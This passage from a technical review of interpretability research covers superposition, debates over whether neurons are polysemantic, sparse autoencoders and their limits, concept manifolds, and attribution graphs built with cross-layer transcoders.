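The ReLU is essential. Without it, the first feature alone would give (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), because the stored number also lowers the second output. The expected error would be 2p, which is always higher than the error from dropping a feature. The abstract of *Toy Models of Superposition* describes the general pattern as compression "at the cost of 'interference' that requires nonlinear filtering".

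When the features occurred often, a network with two dimensions for five features represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When the features were rare, it represented all five and spaced their directions evenly, like the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 of its strength to each neighbour. A negative bias removes this leakage, and slightly longer vectors offset what the bias subtracts from the active feature. If each vector has a squared length of 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, a single active feature comes out as 1 and the other four as 0. But if two features that are not neighbours are active, both come out as 0, and the one between them comes out as 0.45. The output omits two features that are present and includes one that is absent, which is tolerable only if such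 pairs are rare.

Elhage and colleagues found other regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. In an opposite pair, two features share one dimension, so each takes up half a dimension. In a triangle each takes up two-thirds, and in a pentagon two-fifths. The networks tended to settle on such fractions rather than on values in between. They also switched abruptly from ignoring a feature to giving it its own dimension or storing it in superposition. The paper compares these switches to phase changes in physics, such as the melting of ice.

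These results are strong evidence that small networks superpose features when the features are rare and outnumber the available dimensions. Applying them to InceptionV1 requires further argument because the basic toy model differs from it in two ways. The toy model's features are independent of each other, unlike breeds of dog or makes of car. Its narrow layer also has no ReLU, which makes it more like a transformer's residual stream than a layer of neurons. A variant with a ReLU in that layer developed both polysemantic neurons and neurons that represented a single feature.

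Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence of superposition than they appear. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes the two ideas and notes that neuroscientists were already discussing polysemantic neurons in the 1960s. Suppose that a layer of two neurons, before any ReLU, represents cats by the direction (0.6, 0.8) and cars by (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron responds positively to both, so it is polysemantic. But this is not superposition, because there are no more features than neurons and the two directions are at right angles. Rotating the coordinates would separate the features perfectly.

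One can accept the toy models and still doubt that most neurons in real networks are polysemantic, or that superposition explains the ones that are. Whether the residual stream has to hold more features than it has dimensions is a further question.

### Cammarata's reassessment of InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of "Zoom In", found the car circuit with Olah in 2019. In October 2026, when he was a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread it. He writes that the group thought the car was hidden in the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it. On re-examination, he says, nothing in the network uses that combination of neurons. In the four-breed example, this would mean that no neuron adds up the four activations and subtracts 1. He attributes the spread of the car signal to ordinary generalisation and composition.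 This was the only circuit of its kind that the group showed, and he knows of no other published example.

This removes the main evidence "Zoom In" gave for superposition, because a signal that no later neuron recovers doesn't save the network any neurons. Superposition could still occur elsewhere, but the burden of proof now falls on those who claim it does, especially since one of the people who discovered the original example rejects it.

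Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article on the essay. Olah and colleagues had used feature visualization to explicitly rule out a shared feature, but later work by Geirhos and colleagues gives reason to trust that method less. The tests used on the curve detectors are better suited to settling the question. If Cammarata is right, plain drawings of a V should excite the neuron, and cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V should not. His account would also have to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs.

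Most of the essay's argument about vision depends on retrained networks. When the group first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this partly to flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and partly to weak tools that made the result look worse than it was. He kept the network's size and training data the same and retrained it with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret.

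The better architecture could have reduced superposition, so this result alone neither disproves superposition nor identifies the cause. Cammarata's experiment with size is more informative. If neurons respond to unrelated things because networks have too few neurons, a smaller network should have more mixed neurons. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible throughout. The smaller networks had coarser concepts. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had several neurons for specific kinds.

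The basic toy model could not have behaved this way, because its features are unrelated and cannot be sensibly merged. With real images, a network can also group a feature with similar ones instead of dropping or superposing it, so a network short of neurons may not do what the toy model did. However, the claim still depends on someone's judgement of what counts as easily interpretable, and a broad enough label can make almost any group of images look coherent.

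### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to a motif he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one meaning and, during training, extends to related meanings, which can lead to further ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it combined two unrelated things.

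Superposition would group features in a neuron almost arbitrarily, requiring only that they rarely occur together. A researcher who knows that a neuron responds to cats could then infer almost nothing about what else it responds to. With recursive generalization, each meaning develops from an earlier one, and each step should make sense.

The idea is easy to apply too generously, because one can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Evidence from training is therefore much better than a plausible story about the finished neuron. The order in which a neuron acquired its meanings supports the explanation if it follows the chain, but not if the two ends came before the middle. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow along such chains everywhere he has looked. He also retrained the original InceptionV1 design and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret, which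 turned out to be expanding to respond to things related to what they already detected.

Even where he is right, a weight from the "do it yourself" neuron doesn't show whether the later neuron uses it to recognise a suffix or a phrase. A shared history makes the possible meanings easier to find and remember, but a researcher still has to work out which one matters for a given connection.

### From almost no neurons to 90 per cent

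Earlier scores for neurons in language models were very low. Cammarata cites Anthropic's 2023 work on a small one-layer model, where the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project he started at OpenAI, published the same year, used a language model to explain neurons and found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

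In his preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's output. In many recent models, a neuron reads two numbers from the residual stream, called the gate and the up value, and outputs

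activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. With a gate of 2 and an up value of 3, the activation is SiLU(2) × 3 ≈ 1.76 × 3 ≈ 5.3. With an up value of −3, the activation is −5.3, and the neuron pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. The two signs can mean different things, so it is reasonable to interpret them separately. Doing so also makes the standard easier to meet, because a neuron whose positive outputs concern chemistry and whose negative outputs concern football counts as having two clean poles.

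Cammarata attaches several caveats to the 90 per cent figure. The biggest is that it depends on how weak an activation one counts. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but also responds more weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether it responds to one thing or three depends on the cutoff and on how broadly one defines a thing. The figure also varies with depth in the network and with whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing.

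Errors by the automatic tools can also lower the figure. The tool used to audit the *Titanic* neuron looked only at the preceding text, so it reported unrelated functions in many cases where the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat". When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures. He kept a single score in the essay mainly because early readers wanted a rough number, and he warns against taking it as precise.

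The models, tools and criteria all changed between 2023 and 2026, and the recent audits count poles, whereas the earlier work counted neurons. The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much clearer neurons have become. At least part of the low early scores may be due to poor explanations, and part of the high recent score may be due to lenient ones.

### Testing neurons in a larger model

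In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tried to replace such judgements with measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of a single larger one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers identified three results that would have counted against neurons as units of analysis: neurons might have no identifiable role on their own, respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs for a short description, or have descriptions too vague to predict anything.

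To find out which activations matter, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations to zero on each forward pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If the original loss were 2 nats, this would add 0.058 nats, making the correct token about 6 per cent less probable. The result supports Cammarata's focus on strong activations, because the weak ones that make neurons look messy contribute little to the predictions.

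The group then studied circuits as well as the texts that activate a neuron. They traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and how later neurons used its output, and sorted these patterns into clusters, called modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more causal effect than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They used random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, as a baseline, since having few modes would mean little if these mixtures had equally few. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

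Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the group tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | Random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token | The most damage from ablation that a simulation could repair | 73% repaired |
| Write text that excites the neuron | The strongest activation in 10 billion tokens of text | Exceeded |

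The first test is fairly easy, since a judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado should be able to pick out a passage about Denver from random text. A description that lists two unrelated topics could work just as well. Simulation is harder because it requires using the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token. If ablating a neuron did 0.08 nats of repairable damage, a score of 73 per cent would mean that the simulated activations undid about 0.058 nats of it. None of the three tests requires the neuron to have a single meaning, so they support the more modest claim that a short description captures most of what a neuron does when it fires strongly.

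Two other groups also found neurons more usable than their reputation suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the features from sparse autoencoders, the additional networks researchers had adopted to separate superposed features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on another about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. It is polysemantic by the old definition, but it adds "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

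Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends partly on whether one examines its inputs or its output. The output matters more for predicting the neuron's effect, but predicting when that effect will occur still requires knowing that the neuron responds to both the Gospel and the password cracker.

### Objections to the new view

The essay had an enthusiastic reception, but several prominent researchers were unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture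 significantly. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's description fits the essay better than it fits the companion study, which came out three weeks later and tested specific predictions. Hilton's point is harder to answer. Knowing what each neuron does on its own doesn't explain how millions of them produce an answer together.

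This gets worse in larger models, which need more neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the sparsity test to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep on every token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models.

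The same post reports that Goodfire's 7.8 per cent leaves out the "shared expert", a block of neurons that processes every token, which the original test left untouched. With these neurons included, the model keeps about 18 per cent under Goodfire's rule, or 12 per cent if one ranks all the neurons together. The routing may also make the neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective on the tokens that the router sent them, but they looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the router depends much less on the token's identity.

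These figures weaken the claim that very few neurons matter on any one token. They are little evidence of whether neurons are polysemantic, since a neuron can fire rarely but for unrelated reasons, or fire often and still have a single broad meaning.

There is also older evidence from vision against treating neurons as the right unit. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations because the network spreads its representations over many neurons. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this result is compatible with Cammarata's view that later architectures made neurons easier to interpret, but it counts against any claim that neurons are always the natural parts of a network.

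### Whether the residual stream must be crowded

None of this settles what happens in the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. Clean neurons may even strengthen the case for superposition there. A model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons has 36,864 in total, all writing to a stream of perhaps 768 dimensions, or 48 neurons per dimension. If most neurons contribute something different, their directions have to overlap.

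The stream can tolerate more overlap between features when fewer of them are active at once. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. If 20 other features are active at a strength of 1, their combined interference with a feature of the same strength is around √20 × 0.036 ≈ 0.16, which a later neuron could filter out. With 500 others, the interference is about 0.81, nearly as large as the feature itself.

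Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream needs it much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, which a network would probably gain little by correcting. She also cites results from a method that splits a model's weights into parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. She limits the claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, because a model with spare capacity has no need to compress anything.

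Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, agree about the residual stream but describe the neurons as polysemantic. They argue that even a perfect list of features would not remove the difficulty, because the model would still have to write and read those features through a low-dimensional stream, and the effective weights between them would overlap.

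The argument from counting is strong but not conclusive, because different neurons can write the same information, and many features can be built from a few. Three yes-or-no properties, each with its own direction at right angles to the others, are enough to tell eight tokens apart. A residual stream of 768 dimensions could likewise distinguish 50,000 tokens without superposing any features, if it represented each token as a combination of shared properties. Whether the stream has to superpose features depends on how many separate properties it represents, and there is no agreed way to count them.

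The count also assumes that features are directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector (a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. If a direction stood for one feature, lengthening the vector should only have intensified the same behaviour. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Because he trained the vectors to have these effects, they may be unlike anything the model produces by itself. But they are a reason not to assume that each direction in the stream has one meaning, the same assumption that caused problems with neurons.

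## Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

If a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, rotating the axes cannot separate them all. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of overlapping directions, called a dictionary, and represents each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. From 2023, many researchers used these learned directions instead of neurons as the nodes of circuits.

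### How an autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. If these directions have length 1, training minimises

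loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ_i f_i.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the features, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with no decoder bias:

| Feature | Encoder | Output for x = (3, 4) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | max(0, x₂ − 1.5x₁) | 0 | (0, 1) |
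| 3 | max(0, 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 12.5) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the input exactly, and the penalty is 5λ. Features 1 and 2 could also produce this vector, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but the penalty would be 7λ. Training therefore favours the description with one feature. The same encoder activates only feature 1 for (5, 0) and only feature 2 for (0, 5).

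Raising λ leaves fewer features active on each input and makes the reconstruction worse. It also shrinks the activations that remain. With λ = 1, the loss in the example is lowest when feature 3 outputs 4.5 instead of 5, because the small error adds less to the loss than the lower penalty removes. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the architecture to reduce such side effects. Another common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active features.

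A larger dictionary gives a better reconstruction for the same number of active features, but a low loss doesn't guarantee a useful description. An autoencoder with one feature for every vector in the data could reconstruct the data perfectly without explaining any of it. Researchers therefore have to check separately what the features respond to and what effects they have.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

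Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, independently developed the same approach.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models whose neurons each had one meaning. Even when they allowed only one neuron to fire at a time, neurons still had several meanings, because this lowered the loss. Suppose four equally common contexts each require a different next token, and a model has one on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for one context, the other three remain indistinguishable and the average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for two, each state leaves two possible tokens and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

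So the group extracted features after training instead. It trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and concentrated on one with 4,096. One of the researchers scored samples of weak and strong activations for interpretability, without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. Claude also wrote explanations and used them to guess which tokens a feature or neuron would promote. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, where chance was 50 per cent. These results are convincing evidence that the features are easier to interpret than the neurons in this small model.

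One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature. Among strong activations, the share is 98 per cent. The neuron most correlated with this feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so examining neurons one at a time would not have revealed the feature. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum made the model produce Arabic text. These effects are good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on their effects on the output.

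*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) then tested whether the method worked on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Another responded to errors in code, such as division by zero or a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence.

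Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text that activated a feature matched its description, on a scale from 0 to 3. Strong activations of four chosen features matched consistently, and randomly selected features scored higher than neurons. But Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present.

Their causal evidence came largely from steering, which here means fixing a feature at a chosen value while the model runs:

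| Feature | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times its maximum | The model identified itself as the bridge |
| Code errors | 3 times its maximum | The model reported an error in correct code |
| Code errors | −5 times its maximum | The model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug |
| Addition | 5 times its maximum | The model answered 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |

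Steering shows that a direction can produce the predicted behaviour, but it uses extreme values that never occur in normal use. Removing a feature at its natural strength is a better test of what it usually does. In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". The two features whose removal most affected the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

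### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 leave gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers of the network, including the one with these neurons, and repeated the original test with drawn curves. Some of the learned features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations that no single neuron covered. The network represented these orientations through combinations of neurons. Because the earlier work had specified in advance what a curve detector should do, this is some of the clearest evidence that autoencoders can find something that a careful study of neurons missed.

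Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend on the penalty the researcher chooses.

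To save computing power, Gorton had trained on only one of the parallel branches in that layer, assuming that each feature would belong to a single branch. In a later autoencoder trained on all the branches, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight in the original branch. This contradicted the assumption, so the first set of features was probably incomplete.

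### Missing information and splitting features

Autoencoders for language models are incomplete too. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the loss rose 21 per cent as much as it did when they removed the MLP altogether. The largest dictionary reduced this figure to 5.5 per cent. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained.

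Enlarging the dictionary improves its coverage of concepts only slowly. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. About 65 per cent of that dictionary's 34 million features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left some 12 million in use. A concept typically had an even chance of getting its own feature if it appeared about once in every 12 million tokens, roughly one token per working feature. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. The autoencoder can still represent rarer concepts by combining features, but no single feature then identifies them.

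Larger dictionaries also split single features from smaller ones into several. For the one-layer model, the dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which fired mainly on letters, on digits, and on strings that encode ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

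Bricken and colleagues suggested that a model has an ideal set of features in tight clusters, which a small dictionary summarises. If so, splitting is harmless and even convenient, since researchers can choose the level of detail. But a general feature can also fail to fire where a more specific one fires instead. For example, a feature for words that start with L may not fire on "lion" because another feature represents that word. This problem, called absorption, makes a simple description of the general feature wrong, and the error is hard to see from the examples that activate the feature.

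### Different features from different seeds

An ideal set of features should appear each time someone trains an autoencoder on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They paired the features from two runs to maximise similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Two runs shared only 30 per cent of the roughly 131,000 features in each Llama 3 8B dictionary, and 42 per cent of the roughly 33,000 in each dictionary for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical run's features appeared in no other run.

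Many of the features that the runs did not share had good explanations, so a single run misses some interpretable features. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

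That conclusion may be too pessimistic about the features that matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare details of wording or spelling, but as a group they occupied similar subspaces in different runs.

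In three dimensions, for example, one run might choose the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might choose (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No direction in the first set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so none would count as shared, yet both sets span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable autoencoders by pooling features from several runs, without reducing the variance explained.

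### Tests against simpler methods

There is no known list of true features to check autoencoders against, so another way to judge them is to see whether they help with a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. The test set included new kinds of jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that looked harmful. The researchers expected a classifier based on a few interpretable features to generalise well because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

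An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of request. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than the one on the residual stream, which suggests that the reconstruction left out relevant information. The team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority because of this and similar work.

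*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a similar result across many classification datasets. Features sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve performance. Smith and colleagues did find autoencoders useful for spotting formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, though simpler methods might have found these too.

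These results are strong evidence against using current autoencoders as classifiers when labelled examples are available. They are weaker evidence about whether the features are real, because a probe is trained on labels for the task and an autoencoder is not. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended. The poor performance on reconstructions is a problem either way, because it shows that information is lost.

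Newer designs address particular faults. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries, so the first features must give a reasonable reconstruction without the later, more specific ones. Smith and colleagues thought this had substantially reduced absorption. In June 2026, Anthropic described an autoencoder trained on the residual stream averaged over a whole conversational turn. When a model wrongly answered a number puzzle, an ordinary autoencoder's top features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new one's top feature concerned wrong answers to such puzzles. A judge model rated the turn-level features the better full description 77 per cent of the time. But they were less useful for picking the right turn out of ten, with 74 per cent accuracy against 95 per cent for the ordinary features. Anthropic still uses autoencoders to find features linked to worrying behaviour, where researchers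 may not know in advance what to label.

### Features that lie on a curve

All these designs describe activations with single directions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) tested that description on the number of characters a line already contains, which can be measured exactly. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks this count to predict when a line will break in text with a fixed line width.

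When the researchers averaged the activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe could still predict the count very accurately (R² = 0.985), so a probe's accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along one direction. Removing the six-dimensional subspace damaged the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it was another token. Replacing the part of the activation that encoded one count with the average for another changed when the model broke the line.

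A straight line would be a poor way to store the count. Keeping 150 values a fixed distance apart would require some very long vectors, which transformers handle badly. It would also make the count hard to compare with the line width, since an attention head compares vectors by multiplying them. In a simplified version, let the count be an angle of 2 degrees per character on a circle, and let a head rotate it by 10 degrees before comparing it with a width of 50:

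| Characters so far | Straight line: count × width | Circle: cosine after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 45 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 0.98 |

The score keeps rising on the straight line, but on the circle it peaks five characters before the limit, so the head can signal that the end is near. The real model's extra dimensions let it distinguish neighbouring counts more sharply, and several heads use different rotations.

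Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and its dictionary contained ten features for the count. Each feature covered a range of values, such as 35 to 55, and usually two or three were active at once. Together they reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues therefore consider the features and the curve both valid descriptions, but they say that dividing the curve into features imposes a "complexity tax". If "feature" means the property the model tracks, then the claim that each feature is a single direction is false for this count. The directions are still a workable approximation, much as the ten curve detectors approximate a continuous representation of orientation.

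In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, years, colours and temperatures. They call the shapes "manifolds", meaning curved structures with few dimensions. In principle, an autoencoder could cover a curve in three dimensions with three features that are active together, but all five types they trained, including TopK and Matryoshka, spread each shape over many partly redundant features. Among the features for years, some responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so fired once every ten years.

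Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several of the negative results. Different runs can divide the same curve in different places, and strengthening one feature can push the activation off the curve, which would make steering unreliable. The explanation is plausible for continuous quantities, but it fits less well with the finding that unstable features mostly respond to rare details of wording.

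Studying a curve directly is easiest when researchers already know which quantity to vary. To find shapes without knowing the quantity in advance, Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by which ones tended to fire together or exclude each other. This recovered the shapes for colour and temperature and revealed a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard the method as an unreliable workaround because many features respond to parts of more than one shape. They call for new tools that treat curved structures as basic units.

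## Tracing circuits between features with attribution graphs

A list of active features suggests what a model represents on an input, but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. In 2024, Marks and colleagues built circuits whose nodes are features from sparse autoencoders, using gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affects later features and the output. Researchers have since used such sparse feature circuits to explain gender bias and how models process syntax, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*.

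These circuits connect features from autoencoders, each of which describes the activations at one point in the model. There is usually an MLP between two such points, and its non-linear neurons make the effect of one feature on another depend on everything else in the input. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP. It turns the MLP's input into a list of sparse features and uses them to predict the MLP's output. The connection between two features then depends on the first feature's activation, which varies with the input, and a fixed weight.

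In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They report that the transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

### A replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Several layers of a model often strengthen the same feature one after another, so ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, list it many times. The group used cross-layer transcoders instead. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

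a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ the activations of the features that read it, and ŷ^ℓ the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

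Replacing the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, a replacement that differs from the original on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

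The group therefore corrected the replacement separately for each prompt. For example, if an MLP outputs (3, 4) and the transcoder predicts (2.5, 4.2), adding the fixed error (0.5, −0.2) restores the original output. The group also froze the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalization layers at their values on that prompt. The corrected model reproduces every activation and output of the original exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because the correction forces the match.

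### Nodes, edges and pruning

An attribution graph shows how the corrected model produces one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes send input to other nodes but receive none, so any node that depends on them is only partly explained.

The strength of an edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

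where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between the two. A source with activation 2.0 and a weight of 0.6 contributes 1.2. If the features are at different token positions, the weight includes the frozen attention. For example, a head that gives the source's position a share of 0.8, and whose OV matrix connects the features with a strength of 0.75, supplies a weight of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

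The incoming edges add up to the target's value before its threshold:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Second feature | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
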